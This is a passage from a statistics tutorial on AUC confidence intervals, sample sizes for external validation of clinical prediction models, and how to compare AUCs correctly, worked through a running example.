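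The modified Wald interval fails because its formula uses only the total number of patients, not how many had the event. In the running example, with 20 events and 80 non-events, it runs from 0.77 to 0.93, a width of 0.16. The Hanley-McNeil interval, which accounts for the small number of events, is 0.22 wide. Kottas and colleagues recommend the modified Wald interval only for studies with a ratio of events to non-events between 1 to 1 and 1 to 2, and the ratio in the running example is 1 to 4.

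The evidence is less clear when the scores of events and non-events have different spreads. Kottas and colleagues found that the logit interval's median coverage fell to 89% when the events' scores varied less than the non-events'. When the events' scores varied more, the coverage of all their preferred intervals fell far below 95%. But Qin and Zhou found good coverage for the logit interval when the events' standard deviation was twice that of the non-events. Cleves also simulated a 1-to-2 ratio of standard deviations and found that the DeLong standard error was accurate from about 25 patients per group. Kottas and colleagues' poor results are surprising because the DeLong formula doesn't assume equal spreads.

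The set-up of the simulation may be the cause. The modified Wald interval depends only on the estimated AUC and the number of patients, yet it became narrower as the events' spread grew. The interval would narrow if the simulated AUCs had risen above their intended values, and intervals centred on the wrong AUC would also miss the intended one. Until someone repeats the experiment, the other two studies, which agree with each other, are the better guide.

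### Simulations built from real models

The outputs of real models may not follow normal distributions. André and colleagues checked this for 12 medical classification tasks on images including X-rays, CT scans, skin photographs and endoscopy images, with 19 trained models per task. They tested the raw outputs of these 228 combinations of model and task against five standard families of distributions. They could reject the normal distribution for 73% of the combinations and the best-fitting family for 58%.

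They therefore built their simulated populations from the real outputs. They used kernel density estimation, which places a small, smooth bump of probability around each real case's outputs and adds the bumps together. This gave a population whose AUC they could calculate and from which they could draw any number of new cases. For each combination they drew 10,000 test sets at each of nine sizes from 10 to 250 cases, and calculated bootstrap intervals for every set. They did the same for 12 segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines an organ or a tumour, so the study covered 24 tasks and 456 combinations. Repeating the analysis with other kinds of bump didn't change the main findings.

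In the median combination, percentile bootstrap intervals for the AUC reached 92.5% coverage with about 25 cases, but the median interval was still wider than 0.05 with 1,000 cases. Intervals can have high coverage and still be imprecise. For example, with 12 events, 13 non-events and an observed AUC of 0.85, a Hanley-McNeil interval would run from 0.69 to just above 1. Such an interval can easily contain the true AUC in more than nine samples out of ten, because it includes almost every value one would have expected beforehand.

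The figure of 25 cases comes from 12 tasks, only six of which had two classes. The others had three to six classes, such as grades of eye disease, so a model had no single AUC for them. Researchers can calculate an AUC for each class against all the others and average them (macro-averaging), or pool all the case-and-class combinations into one yes-or-no problem (micro-averaging). Macro-averaging needed more cases for the same coverage, probably because each class's AUC depends on the few cases in that class. With two classes, macro-averaging gives the ordinary AUC, because the ranking for one class is the reverse of the ranking for the other. The published medians mix both kinds of task, and the results for 1,000 cases are for macro-averaged AUCs only, so they are a reasonable but inexact guide to the precision of a two-class clinical test.

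The number of cases in a test set also doesn't show how many events it contains. In one skin-cancer task, only 117 of 6,541 test images showed a melanoma. A random sample of 25 of these images would contain no melanoma about 64% of the time, and its AUC would then be undefined. For a test like this, 25 cases are too few for a dependable interval.

The same task produced some of the worst failures in the study, though for accuracy (the share of cases classified correctly) rather than the AUC. With test sets of 50 images, the intervals for seven models that were about 98% accurate had a coverage of only 57% to 69%. Coverage was this low because a model with 98% accuracy classifies all 50 images correctly in about 36% of samples, and the bootstrap interval then runs from 1 to 1, as it does when the observed AUC is 1. All the coverage failures for accuracy at this size came from tasks with unbalanced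 classes, as did 18 of the 23 failures for balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class).

### Choosing a bootstrap

In the simulations by André and colleagues, the basic bootstrap generally had the worst coverage because its intervals were shifted relative to the percentile method's. The shift averaged only 0.003 but lowered coverage by about 2 percentage points. The only clear exception was macro-averaged average precision, a different measure of ranking, for which the other two methods did poorly.

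BCa had better coverage than the percentile method for micro-averaged AUCs at all nine sample sizes, and the gap mattered most in the smallest samples. However, BCa had very poor coverage for medians, and it got worse as the sample grew. BCa relies on recalculating the statistic with one case left out at a time, which gives at most three different values for a median. The AUC usually takes many more values, so this problem shouldn't affect it unless the model separates the groups perfectly or nearly so.

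The percentile method had adequate coverage for medians, and André and colleagues call it the most robust of the three methods across settings. Qin and Zhou found that its coverage for the AUC was less accurate than empirical likelihood's. The percentile-t bootstrap, a variant that also rescales each resample by its own standard error, had coverage above 95% in most of their settings and required the most computing.

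Researchers who have each patient's score and want an interval for a single two-class AUC can therefore start with DeLong's standard error on the logit scale. BCa is a reasonable alternative. The symmetric DeLong interval is acceptable once each group has about 100 patients, though it is still slightly too short at high AUCs. If the observed AUC is exactly 1, none of these methods gives a usable interval. Readers who have only the published AUC and the two group sizes can use the Hanley-McNeil standard error on the logit scale, although none of these simulations tested that combination.

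For the external test in the running example, this advice leads to the logit interval calculated earlier, 0.70 to 0.93.

### Reliable intervals that are too wide to be useful

An interval from 0 to 1 has 100% coverage but is useless, and some methods come close to this in practice. André and colleagues tested intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees at least 95% coverage at any sample size. For the average overlap between a model's outline and an expert's, these intervals were typically more than three times as wide as the bootstrap's. Because width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, matching the bootstrap's width would take about ten times as many cases.

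Good coverage is therefore only a minimum requirement. If the paper in the running example reports a logit interval of 0.70 to 0.93, the method has worked as intended, but the interval is still too wide to tell whether the model is much worse than at the first hospital or slightly better. No statistical refinement would settle this. A sounder method will often give a wider interval, which authors may be tempted to see as a disadvantage.

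A method with poor coverage makes a small study look more precise than it is. For the running example, the modified Wald formula gives a width of 0.16, which is about what the Hanley-McNeil formula would give for 190 patients with the same share of events. A reader who compares only widths would think the study had almost twice as many patients as it did. The effect is worse when the observed AUC is high. A narrow interval from a small test set is a reason to check the method and the number of events before trusting the precision.

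### One fixed population

Coverage depends on which AUC counts as the true one. Kampf and colleagues showed this by fitting a logistic regression with 100 predictors to 800 simulated patients and testing it on 200 others. The DeLong interval contained the fitted model's true AUC 94.6% of the time, but it contained the AUC that the model would have had with perfectly estimated coefficients only 68.4% of the time. The interval describes the fitted model, so it is a poor guide to what the same method could achieve with unlimited training data.

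In every simulation described here, the test patients come at random from the same fixed population that defines the true AUC. In a real external test, that population is the patients of the participating hospital, so the coverage figures apply only to the AUC at that hospital. The simulations by André and colleagues used more realistic score distributions than the others, but each of their populations is a smoothed copy of one existing test set. Any type of patient missing from that set was also missing from all 10,000 samples. They also drew every case independently, so their coverage figures don't apply to test sets with several images per patient.

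An interval's coverage depends on whether its target is the AUC at the test hospital or the average AUC across hospitals. Suppose a model's true AUC averages 0.85 across hospitals, with a between-hospital standard deviation of 0.05, and a test at one hospital includes 20 events and 80 non-events. A symmetric interval with exactly 95% coverage for that hospital's AUC would contain the average AUC about 86% of the time. With 200 events and 800 non-events, this would fall to about 49%, because a larger test set narrows the interval but does not bring the hospital's AUC closer to the average.

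## How many patients an external test needs

A better interval method can't make up for a test set that is too small, so researchers have to consider its size before collecting data. For many years the standard advice was to test a model on at least 100 patients who had the event and 100 who did not. Newer methods calculate the required size for each model and population, and it can be several times larger.

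### Where the rule of 100 events comes from

Vergouwe and colleagues proposed the rule in 2005, basing it on a calculation about significance tests. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, explain that the aim was an 80% chance of detecting that a model's performance differed from a chosen value, for example that its AUC was off by 0.1. That is a big difference, which in the running example would mean a fall from 0.88 to 0.78. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. Pavlou and colleagues calculate that when 10% of patients have the event, telling an AUC of 0.75 apart from a target of 0.72 takes about 470 events.

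Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, reached a similar rule by resampling. They used a British database of general practice records on more than 2 million people and six published models that predict cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes in men or women. They treated each model's performance in the whole database as its true performance. Then they drew 10,000 samples at each of twelve fixed event counts, from 5 to 1,000, and tested the model on each sample.

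With 50 events, the mean c-index (a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time) was already within 0.1% of the true value, but the estimates varied too much from one sample to the next. QRISK2 for women had a true c-index of 0.79, and with 100 events, somewhat more than 80% of the samples gave an estimate within 0.04 of it. The confidence intervals reached 95% coverage only as the number of events approached 200.

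Calibration was harder to measure. In the full data, QRISK2 overestimated the risk of the women at highest risk, and even samples with 1,000 events did not fully show by how much. Collins and colleagues recommended at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more.

They also collected examples of what happens without such a minimum. One group used 155 patients, eight of whom died, to test a score for predicting death after chest surgery, and reported a c-index of 0.95 with an interval from 0.91 to 0.99. The Hanley-McNeil shortcut, on the logit scale, gives 0.67 to 0.99 for those counts. Another group tested a model on a dataset with a single event and reported 1.00, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00. With one event, an AUC of 1 means only that the patient who had the event got the highest score.

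The resampling study supports "100 events and 100 non-events" less strongly than it appears to, because its samples kept the low event rates of the database. A sample with 100 events for QRISK2 in men also had 1,753 non-events. The extra non-events greatly narrow the confidence interval for the calibration slope but hardly change the one for the AUC. By a formula from Pavlou and colleagues, the slope of a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.80 would have an interval about 0.36 wide with 100 events and 1,900 non-events, and about 0.61 wide with 100 of each.

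### A good AUC interval beside an unknown calibration

Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, tested the 100-event rule on a model that estimates the risk of deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. They assumed that about 22% of patients had a clot and that the model was perfectly calibrated, then simulated 1,000 external tests with about 100 events each. The AUC was 0.82 and its confidence interval was 0.09 wide on average, which most readers would accept. The interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide, running from roughly 0.8 to 1.2, which leaves open whether the predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. With 200 events, the slope interval was still 0.33 wide.

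Researchers estimate the calibration slope by regressing the outcome on the model's predictions, expressed as log odds. The slope is hard to estimate when most patients have similar predicted risks, because a wide range of slopes will fit the data about equally well. In simulations with a very narrow spread of predictions, Snell and colleagues found confidence intervals for the slope that were more than 1 wide even with about 500 events. The AUC interval depended much less on the spread.

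For the thrombosis model, estimating the AUC with a confidence interval 0.1 wide required 385 patients, 85 of them with clots. Estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.2 wide required 2,430 patients, 531 of them with clots. The total rose to 3,156 in a population with a different case mix, where only 13% had a clot.

An external test can have more than 100 events and still give imprecise estimates. Snell and colleagues cite a test of a model for complications of pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy, that had 185 events. The confidence interval for the calibration slope was 0.48 to 1.32, and even the interval for the AUC was 0.64 to 0.86.

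### The tailored calculation

Riley and colleagues therefore advise researchers to replace the rule with a calculation for the model at hand.

1. State what the external population will probably look like, including the share of patients with the event, the model's AUC and the distribution of its predicted risks. The study that developed the model is the usual source.
2. For each performance measure, choose how wide the 95% interval may be.
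3. Calculate how many patients each measure needs.
4. Take the largest of these numbers.

They do this for four measures. The AUC and the calibration slope are two of them. Another is the observed/expected ratio, or O/E, which divides the number of events that happened by the sum of the predicted risks. A value of 1.2 means 20% more events than predicted. The number of patients it needs is

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

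where φ is the share of patients with the event and SE is the target standard error of the logarithm of the ratio.

The remaining measure is net benefit. For a treatment threshold t, it is

net benefit = sensitivity × φ − (1 − specificity) × (1 − φ) × t/(1 − t)

Sensitivity is the share of events that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-events it leaves unflagged. The calculation uses the standardised net benefit, which is net benefit divided by φ, so its maximum is 1.

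Their worked example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will need ventilation or critical care, or die. Its developers had tested it on 8,239 patients in London, but that was before vaccination, so it needed a new test. Riley and colleagues assumed that 43% of patients would deteriorate, that the AUC would be 0.77 and that the model would be well calibrated.

| Measure | Target width | Patients | Events |
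|---|---|---|---|
| O/E | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.30 | 949 | 408 |
| AUC | 0.10 | 347 | 149 |
| Standardised net benefit, 10% threshold | 0.20 | 38 | 16 |
| Standardised net benefit, 30% threshold | 0.20 | 407 | 175 |

The new test therefore needs 949 patients. If 5% of patients might have missing data, the researchers should recruit 999. Planning around the AUC alone would give a sample size of 347, and the rule of 100 events would give 233.

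Researchers can run the calculation with one line of code in pmvalsampsize, a package for R and Stata. The line printed in the article sets the O/E width to 0.12 instead of 0.22, so anyone who copies it should change that number. By the formula above, a width of 0.12 would require about 1,400 patients instead of 423.

Many machine-learning papers also report measures that depend on a threshold, such as accuracy. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2024), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, added these measures to the package. For the covid-19 model with a 10% threshold, intervals 0.1 wide required 42 patients for sensitivity, 385 for accuracy and 933 for negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the event. The slope needs slightly more than 933, and Whittle and colleagues expect it to need the most patients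 in most studies.

### The running example

The table applies the same method to the external test in the running example, which had 20 events among 100 patients. The calculation assumes that the model is well calibrated and that the log odds of its predictions are normally distributed. The O/E width is larger than in the covid-19 example because the event is rarer, and an error of 0.05 in the average risk is a bigger proportion of 0.20 than of 0.43.

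| Measure | Target width | Patients needed | Width with 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E | 0.5 | 250 | 0.80 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| AUC | 0.1 | 360 to 480 | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| Standardised net benefit, 10% threshold | 0.2 | 280 | 0.34 |

The number of patients needed to estimate the AUC depends on the standard-error formula. The Hanley-McNeil shortcut gives about 480 patients (97 events). Newcombe's formula, which pmvalsampsize uses, gives about 360 (73 events). The formula by Pavlou and colleagues, which assumes normally distributed scores in each group, gives about 350. The shortcut gives a larger number because it assumes the scores are exponentially distributed. By any of these formulas, 100 patients are too few. Researchers who don't know how the scores will be distributed should plan for 480.

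The test is even less informative about calibration. With a confidence interval for the calibration slope 0.95 wide, a perfectly calibrated model could easily produce an observed slope of 0.6 or 1.4. Calibration curves, which plot observed against predicted risk, have the same problem. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 external tests of the covid-19 model with 100 patients each, assuming that every predicted risk was correct. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30%.

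Often the second hospital has only 100 suitable patients. Researchers can then run the sample-size calculation in reverse, before they pay for the data, to estimate how wide the intervals will be. They can also combine data from several hospitals to get more events.

### How narrow is narrow enough?

The weak point of the tailored calculation is the target interval width, which Riley and colleagues acknowledge is a subjective choice. For the covid-19 model, narrowing the slope interval from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the requirement from 949 patients to 2,137. Pavlou and colleagues use a standard error of 0.15 for the slope in their examples, which corresponds to an interval 0.6 wide. With that target, the covid-19 model would require only about 240 patients for the slope, fewer than for the AUC. So the common finding that the slope requires the most patients holds for a strict target but can reverse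 with a looser one.

Riley and colleagues justify their target by its effect on the calibration curve. They simulated many tests of each size and overlaid the curves. With 949 patients, the observed risks on the curves differed by about 0.05 to 0.15 at most levels of predicted risk. With 2,137 patients they differed by 0.05 to 0.10, a small improvement for more than twice the recruitment. With 233 patients, the number given by the rule of 100 events, they differed by 0.20 to 0.25. This is a better argument for a sample size than any fixed confidence interval width, because doctors can judge whether an error of 0.2 in a patient's risk would change the treatment.

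For the AUC, Pavlou and colleagues suggest a confidence interval width of 0.1 because people often use 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 as the boundaries between weak, moderate and strong models. An interval of that width crosses about one boundary at most. Achieving it takes 60 to 170 events for AUCs between 0.64 and 0.85 and event rates between 5% and 30%. A test set needs fewer events when the model is stronger or the event is rarer. In one of their examples, a model for deaths after heart valve surgery with an AUC of 0.77, the test set needed 92 events among 1,610 patients.

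The old rule is therefore a fair approximation if only the AUC matters. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Sample size determination for external validation of risk models with binary outcomes*, which compares several ways of calculating the sample size for an AUC. The methods gave very different numbers. For studies that aim for an interval of a certain width, Zhou and colleagues recommend either the Hanley-McNeil formula or the rule of 100 events, to balance reliability and feasibility. In the running example, the two give nearly the same sample size, with 100 events corresponding to 500 patients.

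But their simulation only partly imitated an external test. Zhou and colleagues refitted the models in each simulated external sample and averaged the AUC over ten random splits of the sample, whereas an external test applies a finished model. The AUCs therefore varied partly because the models differed. This extra variation probably favoured the methods that require more patients. The study also leaves out calibration, so its support for the simple rule doesn't extend to the calibration slope.

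### Enough patients for a good decision

All of these calculations give the number of patients needed for a precise estimate. One could instead calculate the number needed to decide correctly whether to use the model, which can be much smaller.

Suppose an external test finds that using a model gives a net benefit 0.01 higher than treating everybody, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.03. The advantage is not statistically significant, but doctors still have to choose between using the model and treating everybody. If net benefit captures the benefits and harms that matter, they should choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the model. Requiring an interval that excludes zero would mean testing more than four times as many patients, and in the meantime doctors would keep using the option that is probably worse. On this view, the uncertainty should affect whether to collect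 more data, not which option to use today. The argument does not apply to the AUC.

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) turn this reasoning into a sample-size method in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*. Riley, who helped devise the precision targets, also helped develop this method.

1. Use earlier studies to draw a plausible set of true values for the model's AUC, its calibration and the share of patients with the event.
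2. Work out which strategy would truly have the highest net benefit under those values: using the model, treating everybody or treating nobody.
3. Simulate an external test of a given size and note which strategy has the highest net benefit in the test.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the test picks the truly best strategy.

They applied it to the same covid-19 model, imagining that the model had not yet been tested in London and that the evidence came from eight other UK regions. With a 20% treatment threshold, 306 patients were enough for a 90% chance of picking the best strategy.

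The usual sample-size calculation is based on the average width of the confidence interval, so the interval in any one study may well be wider than planned. Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead required a 90% chance of meeting each precision target. This raised the requirement from 351 to 399 patients for the AUC, and from 1,064 to 1,181 for the calibration slope.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues then calculated the value of information, which is how much net benefit doctors can expect to gain by choosing a strategy after the test instead of before it. The slope target required 1,181 patients, while the other measures required at most 522. Going from 522 to 1,181 raised the expected gain by only 8.8%. With 522 patients, calibration errors would mostly stay below 0.1, except at extreme predicted risks. They therefore dropped the slope target and recommended 522.

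Researchers who aim for precision want an estimate that many people can use for purposes the researchers can't foresee. One hospital may treat at a risk of 10% and another at 30%, and some doctors will just tell patients their risk, so the whole calibration curve matters. The value-of-information method instead optimises one decision at a chosen threshold. By this measure, a new test has no value if earlier evidence is so strong that no plausible result would change the decision, even if little is known about the calibration slope at the hospital where the test would be run.

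The methods can also disagree in the other direction. If the model and treating everybody have almost the same net benefit, a researcher who requires a 90% chance of picking the better one needs a huge test set. The value of information would still be small, because choosing the worse one would do little harm.

The smaller number also depends on good earlier evidence. Sadatsafavi and colleagues could use data from about 70,000 patients in the eight regions to estimate how much performance varied between regions. They assumed that London would resemble a random draw from the same distribution. In the running example, the only earlier evidence comes from one hospital, so any starting distribution would be largely a guess, and the recommended sample size would depend on it.

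The paper in the running example also claims that the model kept its performance, as measured by AUC. It gives no treatment threshold and compares no strategies, so a calculation about decisions can't justify its sample size. A precision target can apply to this claim, and by the cautious formula the paper has about a fifth of the patients it needs.

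## What overlapping intervals show about two models or two test sets

In the running example, the claim that the model kept its performance is about the difference between two AUCs, 0.88 at the first hospital and 0.85 at the second. Readers often judge such a difference by checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap. Here the internal interval of 0.85 to 0.91 lies inside the external one of 0.74 to 0.96.

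Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the AUCs is statistically significant, and they can overlap just because one test set was too small. An overlap therefore does not show that two models perform equally well, or that a model generalises because its external result matches its internal one.

### Two AUCs from different patients

Suppose researchers test one model on one group of patients and find an AUC of 0.88, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.92. They test another model on a different group and find 0.80, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.86. The intervals overlap between 0.84 and 0.86. To compare the models, though, the researchers need an interval for the difference of 0.08. The groups share no patients, so their sampling errors are independent and the variances add up:

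SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The two standard errors are about 0.020 and 0.031, so the standard error of the difference is 0.037, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.15. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true AUCs were equal, is 0.03.

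Checking for overlap gives a different answer because it adds the distances from each estimate to a limit of its interval. Here the distances are 0.04 and 0.06, which add up to 0.10, so the intervals overlap even though the estimates differ by 0.08. The correct calculation combines the distances as √(0.04² + 0.06²) = 0.072. This is less than 0.08, so the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. Adding the distances assumes that one estimate is much too high while the other is much too low, which rarely happens.

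When two AUCs have equal standard errors, each 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of its AUC, so the intervals separate only if the AUCs are more than 3.92 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each AUC, so a gap of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors is enough for significance. If the gap is between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors, the intervals overlap even though the difference is significant. Requiring the intervals to separate amounts to using a significance threshold of about 0.006 instead of 0.05.

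The test for a significant difference and the check for overlapping intervals differ most when the two standard errors are equal. If one standard error is much larger, the smaller one has little effect on either calculation. With the standard errors in the running example, a gap of 0.115 would be significant, but the intervals would not separate until the gap reached 0.142.

Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, cites a count by Schenker and Gentleman of more than 60 health science articles that mistakenly treated intervals that just touch as the threshold for significance. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* (2026) still warns researchers against this mistake.

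### When overlap is a harmless rough guide

Cumming offers a better rule for comparing intervals by eye, though it does not replace a calculation. If two 95% intervals overlap by no more than about half the average length of the two overlapping arms, the p-value is about 0.05 or less. If the intervals only touch, it is about 0.01 or less. In the example above, the overlap is 0.02 and the average arm is 0.05 long, so the overlap is 0.4 of an arm and the rule correctly indicates a significant difference.

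Cumming checked the rule for means, proportions and correlations. It holds when the samples are independent, neither interval's arms are more than twice as long as the other's, and, for means, each sample has at least ten members. Cumming did not test the AUC, and advises checking the rule separately for other statistics. The rule should still work for symmetric AUC intervals in reasonably large samples, because the arithmetic is the same as for means.

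It doesn't work well for the running example, where the external arm is 0.11 long and the internal one 0.03. With these arms, an overlap of half the average arm would give a p-value of 0.07. That error is small enough for a reader who only wants a quick impression.

Confidence intervals that don't overlap are always reliable evidence of a difference, even when both AUCs come from the same patients, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard errors. Overlap is only a rough guide to whether a difference deserves a closer look. It doesn't show that two AUCs are equal, since even a large overlap may only mean that the studies were small.

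### Two models tested on the same patients

Papers that present a new model usually compare it with an older one on the same test set. The overlap of the intervals is even less informative in this kind of paired comparison.

Suppose two models have AUCs of 0.85 and 0.81 on the same patients, each with a standard error of 0.03. The intervals are 0.79 to 0.91 and 0.75 to 0.87, so each contains the other model's AUC. If the AUCs came from different patients, the interval for the difference would run from −0.04 to 0.12. But the patients are the same, and a sample that happens to contain many easy patients will raise both AUCs. If the correlation between the two AUCs is 0.8, the variance of the difference is

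0.03² + 0.03² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.00036

The difference in AUC has a standard error of 0.019 and a confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.077, which excludes zero. Each model's own interval includes chance variation in which patients were sampled. The models share most of that variation, and the shared part cancels when one AUC is subtracted from the other.

If researchers tested the two models on separate groups of patients instead of the same group, they would need five times as many patients for each model, or ten times as many in total, to get the same precision.

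### DeLong's covariance term

Researchers who have every patient's scores can estimate this correlation directly, from the shares that the DeLong method uses for a single AUC. Each patient now has two shares, one for each model. With V and A for the first model's shares and AUC, and W and B for the second's, the covariance of the AUCs is

Cov = Σ(V − A)(W − B) / [n₁(n₁ − 1)] over the events + Σ(V − A)(W − B) / [n₀(n₀ − 1)] over the non-events

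The variance of the difference between two estimates is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. *Comparison of ROC Curves*, a guide from the medical statistics software maker MedCalc, explains that the covariance is usually positive because patients who are hard to classify tend to get ambiguous results on both tests. Leaving out a positive covariance makes the standard error too large, so researchers may miss a real difference.

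Suppose a second model gives the seven patients from the earlier worked example the same scores as the first model, except that the third event gets 0.15 instead of 0.30. That event now ranks below the non-event with a score of 0.20, so the AUC falls from 9/12 to 8/12.

| Patient | Share, first model | Share, second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Event 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
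| Event 0.30 or 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Non-event 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Non-event 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Non-event 0.20 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Non-event 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AUCs have variances of 0.046 and 0.067 and a covariance of 0.050, so their difference has a variance of 0.014 and a standard error of 0.12. Ignoring the covariance would give a standard error of 0.34. Applying the single-AUC formula to the last column also gives 0.12, which shows that patients whom both models rank alike add hardly anything to the uncertainty.

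DeLong's test divides the difference in AUC by its standard error and compares the resulting z value with a standard normal distribution. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) checked the test with simulated scores for two models whose true AUCs were equal. In 20,000 trials per setting, the test wrongly found a difference in 4.4% to 5.4% of trials, close to the intended 5%. The smallest simulated test sets had 50 events and 50 non-events, so these results don't cover a test set with 20 events.

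### The paired bootstrap

Bootstrapping can produce an interval for the difference between two models' AUCs without a covariance formula. Researchers resample patients as they would for a single AUC, but calculate both models' AUCs on each resample and take the percentiles of the differences.

To compare two models on the same patients, researchers must score both on each bootstrap sample. Drawing a separate sample for each model removes the correlation between their AUCs, so the interval for the difference comes out as wide as if the models had been tested on separate groups. When the AUCs come from different patients, as in an internal and an external test, researchers should draw from each test set separately.

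Paired data also complicate planning, because the expected difference alone does not determine how many patients a comparison needs. Grolleau and colleagues suggest starting with both models' predictions on a small pilot set. Their software draws many test sets of a proposed size from the pilot set, runs DeLong's test on each, and counts how often the p-value is below 0.05. They recommend a size at which this happens in 80% of draws. In the example with AUCs of 0.85 and 0.81, reaching 80% would take about 1.8 times as many patients as the test had, if the true difference is 0.04.

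### Nested models and reused training data

Researchers often want to know whether adding a predictor, such as a blood marker, improves an existing model. The two models are then nested, meaning the larger one contains all the predictors of the smaller one. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino warned in 2012 that DeLong's test is often misused for this comparison, and advised against using it to test whether the new predictor has value.

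In simulations by Vickers and colleagues, DeLong's test could find no significant improvement in AUC even when a new marker was clearly associated with the outcome. When the marker was useless, the test gave far fewer false positives than the intended 5%. Vickers and colleagues attributed both results to the AUC, which they said had "vastly inferior statistical properties".

Chen and colleagues traced the problem to how the simulations used DeLong's test. The method assumes that both models are fixed and were built without the test patients, but the simulations refitted the models each time and tested them on their own training data. In that setting, adding a useless predictor changes the AUC only slightly, and usually upwards, so the differences don't follow the normal distribution that the method assumes.

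A likelihood ratio test checks whether a new marker carries any information by testing whether it improves a model's fit, while DeLong's test checks whether one finished model ranks patients better than another. A marker can carry information even if the model that uses it, built on a few hundred patients, ranks new patients no better than the old model.

The test is therefore valid for comparing two finished models on external data, whether or not they are nested. In a small test set, though, if the new predictor hardly changes the scores, the whole difference may come from a few pairs of patients that swap order, like the single pair in the table above, and the normal approximation will then be poor.

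Cross-validation causes the opposite error. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, reviewed 210 studies from high-impact journals that had compared models by cross-validation. In 97% of them, the test assumed that results from different folds were independent, even though each fold's patients also help train the models for the other folds.

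Zeng and colleagues checked how DeLong's test performs on cross-validation predictions by making two copies of a real dataset, scrambling the same share of outcome labels at random in each, and training the same algorithm on both. Neither model had an advantage, so a sound test should have found a significant difference in 5% of runs. On data about forest cover, DeLong's test found one in 21% of runs with ten-fold cross-validation, and in 77% when they repeated the cross-validation 30 times, which adds predictions without adding data. A p-value from DeLong's test on pooled cross-validation predictions is therefore much weaker evidence than the same p-value from an external test set.

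### How many claims of a better model could be chance

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined how researchers supported claims that a new model was better in 347 papers from the 2023 conference of MICCAI, a leading venue for medical image analysis. Of these papers, 126 were about image classification and 221 about segmentation. More than 80% claimed that the new method outperformed the others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a significance test.

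They then calculated, for papers that reported enough detail, the probability that the second-ranked method was actually at least as good as the top-ranked one. They call this the probability of a false claim. It can't exceed 50%, because the top-ranked method did better in the data.

For classification, the study used accuracy. When two models classify the same images, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the models have accuracies of 0.81 and 0.80 on 500 images, and both are right on 67% of the images. Then the first alone is right on 70 images and the second alone on 65. Because this split is so even, a claim that the first model is better has about a 33% probability of being false. If both models were right on 78% of the images, the counts would be 15 and 10 and the probability would fall to about 16%.

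These numbers are typical of the field. In the classification papers, the median gap in accuracy between the two best methods was 0.01 and the median test set had 500 images. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of these papers and above 30% in 58%. The corresponding shares of segmentation papers were 53% and 25%. Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that a test set needs to be at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images, to support an accuracy gain of 0.01. The median segmentation test set had 62 images, and about ten times as many are needed to support a gain of 0.01 in the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's.

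The 86% is based on only 43 of the 347 papers, so it represents about 37 papers. These 43 were the classification papers that gave the accuracies and test-set size needed for the calculation. Papers almost never report how often two models are right on the same images, so Christodoulou and colleagues assumed a value of 67%, the median across five model types on 12 other tasks. As the example shows, this assumption can halve or double the result for a single paper, but the overall pattern held when they used the lower quartile (47%) or the upper quartile (83%) instead.

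The study also doesn't show how often claims about AUC are wrong. AUC uses the whole ranking of images, rather than counting each image as right or wrong at a threshold, so a difference in AUC can be clear when a difference in accuracy is not. The calculation treats every image as independent, so where papers used several images per patient, the true probability of a false claim is probably higher than the estimate. A probability above 5% means only that the published numbers don't rule out chance by the usual standard, not that the claim is false.

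### The external result "matches" the internal one

Internal and external test sets contain different patients, so their results can't be paired. In the running example, the AUC falls by 0.88 − 0.85 = 0.03, with a standard error of √(0.016² + 0.056²) = 0.059 and a 95% interval from about −0.085 to 0.145. The data are compatible with an improvement of 0.08, no change, or a fall of 0.14, which would leave the model with an AUC of about 0.74. Combining the logit limits of the two AUCs, which allows for their skew, gives an interval from −0.06 to 0.18.

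Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the external test set. If the internal test set had a million patients, the standard error would still be 0.056.

The fall in AUC is not significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a large fall. By the Hanley-McNeil formula, even an external AUC of 0.75 would not have differed significantly from 0.88. If the true AUC at the second hospital were 0.78, a fall of 0.10, a study of this size would detect the fall only about a third of the time. The nonsignificant result is therefore very weak evidence that performance held up.

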